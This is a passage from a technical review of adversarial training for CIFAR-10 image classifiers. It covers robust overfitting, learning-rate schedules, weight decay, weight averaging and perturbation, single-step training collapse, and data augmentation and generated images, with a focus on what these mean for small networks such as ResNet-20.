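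The newest refinements add much less. CARD improves on AdaAD+IGDM by 0.45 points on ResNet-18 and 0.03 on MobileNet-V2. With a WideResNet-28-10 as the teacher instead, the gains are 0.17 and 0.49. The CGARD paper does not compare CGARD with AdaAD+IGDM, which scores higher on ResNet-18. Baseline results also differ between papers. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES scores 49.18% in the CARD paper and 47.63% in the CGARD paper, a 1.55-point difference that is more than three times the largest of these gains.

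Even the best of these students could score higher without being larger. A PreActResNet-18 is almost the same network as a ResNet-18, and Gowal and colleagues' version, trained with 100 million generated images, scored 58.50%. That is 5 points more than the CARD student and 4 more than the much larger teacher. At this size, the shortage of training images therefore seems to limit the score more than the shortage of parameters.

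The same may not be true of a network as small as ResNet-20. Neither October paper includes a student that small, and distillation closed less of the gap for MobileNet-V2, the weaker of their two students, than for ResNet-18.

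## Learning-rate schedules, stopping time and weight decay

Two networks with the same size, training images and loss can differ by several points of robust accuracy. The difference often comes from the learning-rate schedule, stopping time or weight decay, which are not part of the defence under test.

### Step, cosine and cyclic schedules

At each training step, the optimiser multiplies the gradient of the loss by a learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. With a high rate, the weights move quickly but keep overshooting a good solution. Schedules therefore usually end with a low rate, which is slower but lets the weights settle.

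A step schedule holds the rate constant and divides it by ten at fixed points, as He and colleagues did for the original ResNet-20. A cosine schedule lowers it smoothly. If $\eta_0$ is the starting rate, the rate after $t$ of $T$ epochs (passes through the training images) is

$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_0}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

A cyclic schedule raises the rate in a straight line from zero to a maximum and then lowers it back to zero. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, compared these three schedules and two others. Over 200 epochs, the rates were:

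| Epochs completed | Step | Cosine | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.085 | 0.125 |
| 125 | 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| 175 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.042 |

In ordinary training, the learning-rate schedule strongly affects how long a network needs to reach good clean accuracy. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) note in *Fast is better than free* that a cyclic schedule gets CIFAR-10 networks to the usual benchmark accuracies in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. ResNet-20 originally took about 164 epochs to reach 91.25%. Extra epochs rarely hurt clean accuracy, which usually improves or levels off until the end of training, so it makes sense to keep the last weights.

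*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings of 21 adversarial training methods, only two of which stopped training early.

### Robust accuracy falls late in training

Rice and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 against PGD-10 on the step schedule above. Robust accuracy on the test images jumped when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, peaked at 56.8% soon afterwards, and declined to 48.6% by the end, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling throughout. They named this robust overfitting. Clean test accuracy was slightly higher at the end (86.6%) than at the robust accuracy peak (86.1%), so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the decline.

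Robust accuracy also fell from 71.6% to 68.9% under an ℓ2 budget, from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100, and from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

Changing the learning-rate schedule did not stop robust accuracy from eventually falling during training. Smoother schedules gave smoother curves, but the best network from each was less robust than the best from the step schedule. The cyclic schedule reached its peak near the end of training. Rice and colleagues also tuned the step schedule on a PreActResNet-18. Dropping the rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 raised the best robust accuracy from 53.3% to 54.0%, while starting at 0.5 instead of 0.1 lowered it to 49.0%.

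Accuracy on attacked training images helps explain the decline in robust test accuracy. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), a PreActResNet-18 reached its highest robust test accuracy at epoch 103, when it classified about 60% of the attacked training images correctly. By epoch 200 it classified 84% of the attacked training images correctly, but only 43% of the attacked test images.

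The early peak plausibly occurs because a high learning rate keeps the weights too unsettled to fit the details of individual attacked images. When the rate drops, the weights settle, which at first improves what the network has learned about images in general. After that, further training can reduce the training loss mostly by fitting the particular perturbed images in the training set, which doesn't help on new ones. On SVHN, Rice and colleagues started at a learning rate of 0.01 and the decline began before any drop, which suggests that the level of the rate matters more than the drop itself. They did not claim to have a full explanation, and neither classical statistics nor the newer theory of very large networks predicts the whole pattern.

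### Early stopping and the ranking of defences

Defences lose different amounts to robust overfitting, so their ranking can depend on when somebody measures them. Rice and colleagues trained wide residual networks with plain adversarial training and with TRADES and followed both to the end:

| Robust accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255 | Best checkpoint | Last five epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 56.8% | 48.6% |
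| TRADES | 55.0% | 49.4% |

Plain adversarial training leads the other method by 1.8 points when both are measured at their best checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and trails by 0.8 when both are measured at their last. Comparing the best checkpoint of one method with the last checkpoint of the other can favour either method by more than 6 points.

The original papers made it easy to compare networks stopped at different stages of training. The TRADES code lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76, so the published network, with 56.6% under PGD-20, was near its peak robustness. Mądry and colleagues' 45.8% came from a network trained to the end of its schedule. Rice and colleagues' best checkpoint from plain adversarial training scored 57.7% under the TRADES attack. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the gains from newer methods.

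That conclusion was a little too strong. Pang and colleagues trained both methods on a WideResNet-34-10 with the same weight decay and tested them with AutoAttack. TRADES had 53.80% robust accuracy and the other method 51.93%, although TRADES's clean accuracy was 1.9 points lower. In a 2020 comparison by Gowal and colleagues, TRADES was ahead by 1.1 points. TRADES therefore probably has an advantage in robust accuracy, but a much smaller one than the 11-point gap between the two original papers.

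### Choosing a checkpoint without the test images

The best checkpoints above were chosen by their robust accuracy on the test images, so their scores are slightly too high. To avoid this, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the training images for validation and kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on them. On a PreActResNet-18, this checkpoint had a robust test accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the one chosen on the test set.

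Here, 1,000 images are enough to locate the peak easily because every checkpoint is evaluated on the same images and the decline is around 8 points.

Choosing between two similar settings takes more held-out images. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) sets aside 10% of the training images for early stopping and tries 17 values of ordinary weight decay, each about a third larger than the one before. This leaves 45,000 images for training, compared with 49,000 when 1,000 are held out.

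### The size of the weight-decay and batch-size effects

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, plain gradient descent becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\nabla_\theta L + \lambda\theta\big)$$

At $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.005% per step. An epoch has 391 steps with batches of 128, so weight decay alone would shrink the weights by about 2% per epoch.

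Among the 21 methods that Pang and colleagues listed, nine used a weight decay of 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001. These differences look harmless, and in ordinary training they largely are. With adversarial training on a WideResNet-34-10, they had a large effect on robust accuracy:

| Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
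| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Clean accuracy barely changes with weight decay, so a researcher who chose the weight decay by clean accuracy could easily lose 6 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

With less weight decay, the networks learned faster and began to overfit sooner. Pang and colleagues tested whether this timing explained the whole difference in accuracy. When they lowered the learning rate at epoch 40 for the two smaller weight-decay values, just before overfitting began, clean accuracy caught up with that of the network trained with 0.0005. Robust accuracy didn't, so the larger value does more than delay overfitting.

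The other settings in their study had effects ranging from negligible to about as large:

| Setting | Network | Attack | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size from 64 to 512, same learning rate | ResNet-18 | PGD-10 | 2.9 points |
| Batch size from 64 to 512, same learning rate | WideResNet-34-10 | PGD-10 | 6.4 points |
| The same, learning rate scaled with batch size | ResNet-18 | PGD-10 | 1.1 points |
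| The same, learning rate scaled with batch size | WideResNet-34-10 | PGD-10 | 1.7 points |
| Adam instead of gradient descent with momentum | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 4.5 points |
| Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 10 to 20 epochs | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 0.4 points |

For a fixed number of epochs, doubling the batch size halves the number of weight updates. Doubling the learning rate roughly compensates, so scaling the learning rate with the batch size removes most of the batch-size effect. Pang and colleagues also found that changing the batch-normalisation mode during the training attack changed robust accuracy only slightly.

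Differences between published defences were often smaller than these. At the time, the four best published results under AutoAttack without additional images ranged from 52.84% to 53.74%. Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES on a WideResNet-34-10 and changed only its weight decay, from 0.0002 to 0.0005. It averaged 53.94% over five runs, higher than all four published results, two of which came from a network twice as wide.

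They also tested a schedule for the attack, using a published method that stops PGD early on some training images, once the attack has fooled the network. On ResNet-18 this raised clean accuracy by 3 to 4 points but lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.9 to 2.6 points. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell by less than 1 point, so the tradeoff looks better when measured with PGD-10 alone.

Pang and colleagues ran most settings only once. One run is enough to establish a 6-point effect, but half-point differences in their tables could be due to the random seed.

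### A defence that does nothing

Suppose a researcher adds a component to plain adversarial training, and the component has no effect. The new defence and the baseline both use a PreActResNet-18 and the same 200-epoch step schedule. The researcher runs the baseline's public code to the end and tests the final weights, but saves a checkpoint of the new defence after every epoch and reports the best one.

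*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports that plain adversarial training on this network reaches a robust accuracy of 52.79% at its best checkpoint and 44.44% at the end of training, both under PGD-20. A useless component would therefore appear to add 8.35 points, or 835 test images, if the model with the component were evaluated at its best checkpoint and the baseline at the end of training.

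The usual statistical checks would not reveal the mistake. With 10,000 test images, the margin of error is at most 1.4 points, and the spread over five runs in that paper is below 0.4. More runs would make the false gain look more certain, because each run has the same bias.

Suppose a reviewer notices and asks for the best checkpoint of both methods. The gain should vanish, but it may persist if the baseline's code also uses a weight decay of 0.0002 while the researcher's uses 0.0005. Pang and colleagues found that this difference alone changed a WideResNet-34-10's accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.5 points, even though they selected the best checkpoint for every setting.

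To avoid both errors, the researcher can train the baseline and the new defence with the same code, switching only the component on or off, and use the same validation images to choose both checkpoints. Plots of robust accuracy against epochs would let readers check this.

### Averaging and perturbing the weights

Early stopping avoids robust overfitting by cutting the training run short. Two other methods change the network's final weights.

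Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, $\bar\theta$, and moves it a little towards the current ones after every step:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With $\tau = 0.995$, for example, the copy averages over roughly the last 200 steps, about half an epoch. Training continues with the ordinary weights, and only the copy is tested. While the learning rate is high, the ordinary weights fluctuate around a good region, and averaging cancels much of the fluctuation. The copy thus gets some of the benefit of a lower learning rate before the network starts fitting individual attacked images. Averaging takes almost no extra computation. Gowal and colleagues included it in their 2020 study, and later work combined it with data augmentation.

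Adversarial weight perturbation applies the idea of adversarial training to the weights. It looks for weights whose loss stays low even after a small, damaging change $v$ to the weights themselves:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{v} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta+v,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Each image gets its own perturbation $\delta_i$, but all of them share one $v$. A limit on each layer keeps $v$ to a small fraction of that layer's weights, usually 0.5% of their total length. Training on a batch then goes as follows:

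1. Attack the images with PGD, using the current weights.
2. Take one gradient step on the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the attacked images, up to the limit.
3. Compute the training gradient at these perturbed weights.
4. Remove the perturbation and apply the gradient to the original weights.

The extra step adds about 8% to training time. The motivation is that networks with a small gap between training and test robustness tended to have a flat loss around their weights. Early stopping, TRADES and additional training images all flattened the loss.

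On the PreActResNet-18, the best robust accuracy rose from 52.79% to 55.39%. The last checkpoint improved more, from 44.44% to 54.73% in a run with a limit of 1%, so most of the late decline disappeared. On WideResNet-34-10, plain adversarial training gained 1.4 points under AutoAttack.

The reported gain for TRADES is larger, from 53.08% to 56.17%, but part of it may come from weight decay. The 53.08% matches the leaderboard's figure for the original TRADES network, which used a weight decay of 0.0002, while the runs with weight perturbation used 0.0005. The gain over Pang and colleagues' retrained TRADES is 2.2 points instead of 3.1, which is still substantial.

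Random changes to the weights did not have the same benefit. Changes of up to 30% of the size of the weights left robust accuracy almost unchanged, and changes of 60% or more reduced it. This fits the poor results of Parametric Noise Injection once its noise is switched off.

### Single-step training and its collapse

Adversarial training would be much faster if one attack step were enough. Attacking every training image with FGSM, starting from the original image, had a long record of producing networks with no robustness to PGD. Wong and colleagues found that a random starting point within the budget could fix this. They tested PreActResNet-18 networks with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts, and their step sizes below are on the 0–255 scale, where the budget is 8:

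| Training attack | Colour values at the limit | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the original image | all | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| One step of 8 from a random start | 50% | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| One step of 10 from a random start | 63% | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| One step of 16 from a random start | all | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| PGD-7 | – | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

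The second column follows from the step sizes if we ignore clipping at black and white. A random start lies between −8 and +8. A step of +10 moves the 10/16 of starts that are above −2 to the limit of +8, and leaves the rest between +2 and +8. A step of +16 moves every start to the limit, so the random start makes no difference.

In both runs that ended at 0.00%, the network trained almost only on perturbations at the edge of the budget. It became robust to those, but PGD found adversarial images short of the edge. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. It can happen within a couple of epochs. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal it, since the two collapsed networks in the table have about the same clean accuracy as the best of the others. Testing with FGSM alone would also miss the problem, because the network has overfitted to that attack.

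To detect collapse during training, Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on a single batch of training images at the end of each epoch, which takes less than 1% of the epoch's computation. A sudden drop in robust accuracy means training has collapsed. Stopping at that point recovered robust accuracy of 38.86% for the run that started from the original images and 40.38% for the run with steps of 16, but clean accuracy was only about 71%.

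After catastrophic overfitting, a network fails even on its training images if the attack is stronger than the one it trained on. In robust overfitting, accuracy under the training attack keeps improving on the training images and declines only on test images.

Single-step adversarial training can collapse or lose robust accuracy after its peak, depending on the schedule. Wong and colleagues trained for 30 epochs with a cyclic schedule. When Rice and colleagues used their 200-epoch step schedule instead, the recommended attack step size of 10 led to collapse. A step size of 7 prevented the collapse, but robust accuracy still fell from a peak of 46.3% to 40.2% at the end of training. With a 50-epoch cyclic schedule, robust accuracy finished at 46.8% without early stopping.

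Lin's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, examines why the collapse happens and how to prevent it. One explanation involves abnormal adversarial examples, training images on which the single attack step fails to mislead the network. Training on these distorts the decision boundary, which produces more of them, and their number rises sharply when the network collapses. Lin's first remedy penalises these examples. Another explanation is that some layers learn a shortcut, recognising the one-step attack without becoming robust. The second remedy disrupts this shortcut by perturbing the weights during training. Lin also argues that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all involve memorising particular training patterns.

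Single-step training is still worse than PGD training when collapse is prevented. In the table above, the best single-step network is 4.6 points behind PGD-7. Pang and colleagues found a larger gap on WideResNet-34-10 under AutoAttack, where single-step training reached 44.06% and PGD-10 reached 52.19%, although the single-step network trained for only 15 epochs and the PGD-10 network for 110. Single-step training is useful for trying out ideas when training time is scarce, but its result is a poor baseline for a defence trained with PGD.

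### Does a network as small as ResNet-20 overfit this way?

There is little direct evidence on robust overfitting in networks as small as ResNet-20. Most of the results above come from PreActResNet-18 or larger networks. Rice and colleagues varied the width of a WideResNet-28 and found a gap between the best and last checkpoints at every width they tested. Even the widest network, with 20 times the base number of channels, fell from 58.2% to 51.2% robust accuracy. These results don't show whether the gap persists in much smaller networks.

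The effect may be smaller in ResNet-20, which may lack the capacity to fit attacked training images much better than attacked test images, as robust overfitting requires. Consistent with this, Rice and colleagues found that on TRADES' own 100-epoch schedule, robust accuracy declined for a wider network but not for a PreActResNet-18. They attribute the lack of decline to the smaller network and the shorter schedule together, and the PreActResNet-18 did overfit on the 200-epoch schedule.

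If ResNet-20's 39.1% robust accuracy under plain adversarial training comes from the last epoch, and ResNet-20 overfits as badly as PreActResNet-18, the same run could have peaked at about 47%. If ResNet-20 hardly overfits, the choice of checkpoint makes little difference.

In Rakin and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy was lower for ResNet-56 than for ResNet-32. Overfitting might also explain this drop, but there was no such drop for their widest ResNet-20, which has five times as many parameters as ResNet-56.

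Measuring robust accuracy on training and test images after each epoch of a single 200-epoch ResNet-20 run would show whether the two curves separate.

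## Data augmentation and additional images

The standard remedy for overfitting is more training data. Researchers can get it by altering the images they already have, which is called data augmentation, or by adding new ones. Both have raised robust accuracy, but new images have raised it far more, and the benefit of augmentation depends heavily on the network's size.

### From random crops to learned policies

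CIFAR-10 networks usually train with the augmentation that He and colleagues used for ResNet-20. Padding a 32×32 image by 4 pixels on each side makes it 40×40, which leaves 9 × 9 = 81 positions for a 32×32 crop. With horizontal flips, each training image has 162 versions, and the network sees one at random in each epoch.

Adversarial training depends on these small changes. In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) trained a ResNet-18 with and without them. Robust accuracy was 50.0% with them and 43.2% without, and clean accuracy was 82.4% and 76.3%. (These robust accuracies come from an attack called GAMA, which gave results within 0.3 points of AutoAttack on their ResNet-18s.)

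Stronger augmentations change the images more:

- Cutout blanks out a random square, often 16×16 pixels.
- Mixup blends two images, $\tilde{x} = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2$, and blends their labels in the same proportions.
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the labels by area. If a 16×16 patch of a truck covers a quarter of a cat picture, the target is 75% cat and 25% truck.
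- AutoAugment applies colour changes, rotations and other operations according to a policy that an algorithm has tuned for clean accuracy. RandAugment picks from similar operations at random and has only two settings to tune.

All of these improve clean accuracy in ordinary training. According to *Affinity and Diversity* (2020), the best augmentations in that setting balance variety against closeness to the original data. But *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) found that an augmentation that improves clean accuracy does not always reduce errors under attack.

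### Why early and later results seemed to conflict

Rice and colleagues tried Cutout and mixup as remedies for robust overfitting in a PreActResNet-18. They tuned the strength of each and tested with PGD-10:

| Training | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 additional photographs | 59.8% | 52.9% |

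(The first row's 53.1% is for the checkpoint chosen using validation images.) Cutout and mixup made the late decline much smaller but barely changed the peak. Two other groups also reported in 2020 that stronger augmentation didn't help.

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) reported a clear gain from CutMix in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES for 400 epochs, averaged the weights, and chose checkpoints on 1,024 validation images. Over ten runs each, robust accuracy was 57.50 ± 0.24% with CutMix and 54.44 ± 0.39% with ordinary padding and cropping, a difference far too large to be due to the random seed.

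The two sets of results agree once weight averaging is taken into account. A revised version of the study, *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), includes most of the figures needed to show this:

| WideResNet-28-10 | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Padding and cropping | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% |

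The 52.5% follows from a result for a pair of CutMix networks and appears to be for ordinary weights. Without weight averaging, CutMix gives no improvement, as Rice and colleagues would have predicted.

Rebuffi and colleagues explain the interaction between augmentation and weight averaging by treating averaging as a way to combine several networks with little extra compute. With CutMix, robust accuracy stays level late in training, but the network keeps changing which images it gets right. When they compared three checkpoints from one run on the 10,000 test images, each made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others made. Averaging the weights has roughly the same effect as averaging the checkpoints' predictions, so many of these errors cancel. With padding and cropping alone, later checkpoints are worse, and including them makes the averaged network worse.

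The best averaging lengths support this. Padding and cropping did best when the average covered roughly the last 130 steps, while CutMix did best with the longest average they tried, about 1,000 steps (ten epochs). The top row of the table fits less well, because training without augmentation should overfit most, yet averaging improved it by 7.5 points. Perhaps that network peaked early, while the learning rate was high and its weights were still fluctuating, but Rebuffi and colleagues don't discuss it.

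CutMix also beat the learned policies. With averaging, the same network reached 55.68% robust accuracy using AutoAugment and 55.46% using RandAugment. In the first version of the study, both policies lowered robust accuracy below the baseline, so these results are sensitive to how the policies are set up. Removing three harmful operations from RandAugment (inverting the colours, inverting only the bright ones, and reducing the number of colour levels) raised robust accuracy to 56.51%, and also adding CutMix raised it to 58.09%. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that augmentation for adversarial training has to preserve pixel-level detail, which CutMix does everywhere except at the edges of the patch.

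New augmentations seem to work best when added to classical ones such as flips and rotations. *Rethinking data augmentation for adversarial robustness* (2023) tested five methods and found that those proposed for robustness helped only in such combinations and reduced robustness when used alone.

### Strong augmentation on smaller networks

CutMix helped every network that Rebuffi and colleagues tried, but it reduced the clean accuracy of the smaller ones:

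| Network, with averaging | Robust accuracy, padding and cropping | Change with CutMix | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.52% | +1.76 | −2.55 |
| ResNet-34 | 52.52% | +2.28 | −1.33 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 54.44% | +3.06 | +1.77 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 55.69% | +3.56 | +2.00 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.17% | +2.90 | +1.23 |

On ResNet-18, some of the gain in robust accuracy may therefore come from giving up clean accuracy. Addepalli and colleagues, however, found that CutMix lowered robust accuracy on the same architecture from 50.0% to 41.6%. Their recipe also averaged the weights, so averaging alone does not make CutMix work on a small network. A modified PreActResNet-18 with several further training changes reached 47.7%, still below their baseline.

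They explain such failures with a bound from the theory of learning on one kind of data and testing on another:

$$e_{\text{test}} \;\le\; e_{\text{aug}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \lambda$$

Here $e_{\text{aug}}$ is the error on augmented images, $d$ measures how much these differ from test images, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that a single network could achieve on both. More varied images reduce overfitting, which lowers the error on new augmented images. But they also increase $d$, and a small network has a higher $\lambda$ because it can't fit both kinds of image well. Addepalli and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes both problems worse, because it is a harder task and because attacks change pixels, which is where augmented images differ most from real ones.

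DAJAT trains on simple and complex augmentations together. In the recommended version, each training image appears three times in a batch, once with the default augmentation and twice with AutoAugment. The loss penalises disagreement between the three predictions. Each kind of augmentation has its own batch-normalisation layers, and testing uses only those for the default augmentation. In a version with three AutoAugment copies, sharing the layers lowered robust accuracy from 51.8% to 43.6%.

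RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 trained with DAJAT at 52.48% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 85.71% clean accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues' ResNet-18 with CutMix had almost the same robust accuracy, 52.28%, but its clean accuracy was 5 points lower. DAJAT's main benefit at this size is therefore that it preserves clean accuracy.

*Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* (Li and Spratling, 2023) describes augmentations by their diversity and hardness. Diversity, the variety of the altered images, generally improves both clean and robust accuracy. Hardness is how difficult the images are to learn. Up to a limit, increasing it raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, and beyond that limit both fall. Li and Spratling therefore designed Cropshift, a more varied version of the usual random crop.

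Augmentation schemes built on Cropshift can nearly prevent robust overfitting without averaging. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) reports that, under the stronger of two attacks, robust accuracy with one such scheme fell from 50.66% at the best checkpoint to 50.00% at the end of training. With the paper's own training method, accuracy did not decline from 51.54%, and averaging raised it to 52.30%.

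How hard augmented images can usefully be depends on the network. *AROID* (2023), which learns a separate augmentation for each image during training, states that accuracy and even robustness decline when images are harder than the model can fit. An augmentation tuned on a WideResNet may therefore be too hard for ResNet-20.

### Why robustness needs more images

A made-up example shows why a network can learn to classify clean images from far less data than it needs for robustness. Suppose an image has 3,072 values, each averaging +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 5. The attacker may change every value by 0.5. A classifier that weights all the values equally is almost perfect even under attack. But these equal weights aren't given in advance, so the learner has to estimate a weight for each value by averaging the training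 images after reversing the signs of those in the second class.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1% |
| 3 | nearly 100% | 22% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 93% |

With one training image, each weight is mostly noise. On clean images, the errors from the 3,072 noisy weights largely cancel. An attacker can shift each input value in whichever direction its weight makes harmful, so that the errors add up. Only more training images can make the weights accurate enough to prevent this.

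Real networks are much more complicated, but Rebuffi and colleagues cite a 2018 theoretical result that supports the same conclusion. In that result, the data needed for robustness grows polynomially with the number of input values. They argue that ordinary augmentation can't meet this need because its images stay too close to the originals. To test this, they took 10,000 CutMix images and found each one's nearest neighbour, by a measure of visual similarity, among the training images, the test images and the other CutMix images. The neighbour was a training image for 84% of them and a test image for only 4%, whereas new photographs should be equally close to both sets.

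### Photographs and generated images

The first big improvement came when Carmon and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added 500,000 photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. The photographs had no reliable labels, so they labeled them using a classifier with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. RobustBench lists their WideResNet-28-10 at 59.53% robust accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues later reached 63.05% with the same architecture and photographs but a better training method.

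Additional training images can be generated without using outside photographs. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise in small steps. Rebuffi and colleagues used one trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to generate a million new images, which a separate classifier labelled. They then trained on batches of 30% real and 70% generated images.

A generator trained on the same 50,000 images adds no new observations, but it can still improve robustness because it has learned which combinations of shapes and colours look plausible and can produce many that are not in the training set. Rebuffi and colleagues found that training on generated images alone gave higher robust accuracy than training on the real images alone.

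### Quality, number and training time

Rebuffi and colleagues also tried two older kinds of generator, with a million images each. The quality score is the standard distance from real images mentioned earlier, so lower is better:

| Additional images for WideResNet-28-10 | Number | Quality score | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.4% |
| VDVAE, a variational autoencoder | 1 million | 26.4 | 55.5% |
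| BigGAN, an adversarial network | 1 million | 13.8 | 56.0% |
| DDPM, a diffusion model | 1 million | 6.8 | 60.7% |
| Photographs | 0.5 million | 2.8 | 63.1% |

Since the three generators supplied the same number of images, the 5-point spread between them is due to the images themselves. The photographs did best, even though there were half as many of them. BigGAN's quality score is much better than VDVAE's, but its images improved the result by only half a point more, perhaps because they were too similar to one another.

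Increasing the number of images has a smaller effect. Gowal and colleagues' 2021 WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.4% with 100 million images from a diffusion model, so a hundredfold increase added about 2.7 points. This estimate is rough because the two training recipes may differ in other ways.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a newer diffusion model that generates better images. Their WideResNet-70-16 reached 70.69% robust accuracy, 4.58 points above the previous best without outside photographs. Their WideResNet-28-10 used 20 million generated images, a fifth of Gowal and colleagues' number, and scored 3.9 points higher.

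Some of that gain may come from longer training rather than image quality. According to Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, the recipe for the WideResNet-28-10 runs for 2,400 epochs, where an epoch means 50,000 images of any kind. That is 120 million images, counting repeats. Rebuffi and colleagues had trained for 800 epochs, or 40 million images.

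Wu, Song and colleagues tested the effect of longer training alone, but on a transformer. With the network and its pool of 50 million generated images fixed, increasing training from 2,000 to 6,000 epochs raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.52%. If convolutional networks respond similarly, most of the 2023 improvement came from better images and perhaps one percentage point came from longer training.

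Generated images could also replace real ones in training the same transformer. Its robust accuracy under PGD-40 was 56.9% with only real images, 73.6% with only generated ones, and 73.8% with the best mixture, which was 90% generated.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also trains the classifier to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model. This improved adversarial training consistently across the settings and datasets tested, which suggests that sampled images don't capture everything useful that the diffusion model has learned.

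### Can ResNet-20 use additional images?

None of these experiments used a network as small as ResNet-20, but smaller networks retain more of the benefit from additional images than from CutMix. The table combines results from Rebuffi and colleagues with those from Gowal and colleagues, and shows the gain in robust accuracy over padding and cropping with real images alone. In the first row, the gains from generated images are for PreActResNet-18s measured against a ResNet-18 baseline.

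| Network | Parameters | CutMix alone | 1 million generated images | 100 million generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | +1.8 | +6.1 | +8.0 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | +3.1 | +6.3 | +8.9 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | +2.9 | +6.4 | +8.9 |

The gain from 100 million generated images is only a tenth smaller for the smallest network than for the largest, while the gain from CutMix is more than a third smaller. The bound above may explain this difference, because good generated images resemble test images and so keep $d$ small.

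Combining data augmentation with additional images requires more capacity. Adding CutMix to the 500,000 photographs lowered robust accuracy by 1.0 point on a WideResNet-28-10 but raised it by 0.7 points on a WideResNet-70-16. A WideResNet-28-10 is 135 times the size of ResNet-20, so using every method at once on ResNet-20 would probably be a mistake.

ResNet-20 is far smaller than any network in the table and may already underfit. Additional images mainly help by closing the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. If ResNet-20 classified 45% of attacked training images and 40% of attacked test images correctly, unlimited data would probably bring its robust test accuracy somewhere between the two, a gain of less than 5 points. If the figures were 60% and 40%, the possible gain would be much larger. The single 200-epoch run suggested in the previous section would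 measure this gap, and so would also show whether generated images are worth trying. I would guess that the gain is modest, smaller than the 8 points for ResNet-18.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

RobustBench's extra-data column doesn't count generated images. It lists both DAJAT's ResNet-18, trained on 50,000 images, and Gowal and colleagues' PreActResNet-18, trained with 100 million additional generated images, as using no extra data. The rule is defensible because the generator saw only CIFAR-10, but the 6-point gap between these two entries is weak evidence of which training method is better.

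A researcher comparing two defences should use the same network, real and generated images, labels and mixing ratio for both. The best augmentation strength and weight-average length depend on the method, so the researcher should tune these separately for each defence, using validation images and the same amount of tuning.

Training length also has to match, and epochs can be a misleading unit. DAJAT processes three versions of each image per epoch, although it uses fewer attack steps and so takes about as long per epoch as its baseline, TRADES with weight perturbation and averaging. Addepalli and colleagues report both methods on ResNet-18 at two lengths:

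| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | 110 epochs | 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49.67% | 51.45% |
| DAJAT | 51.48% | 52.50% |

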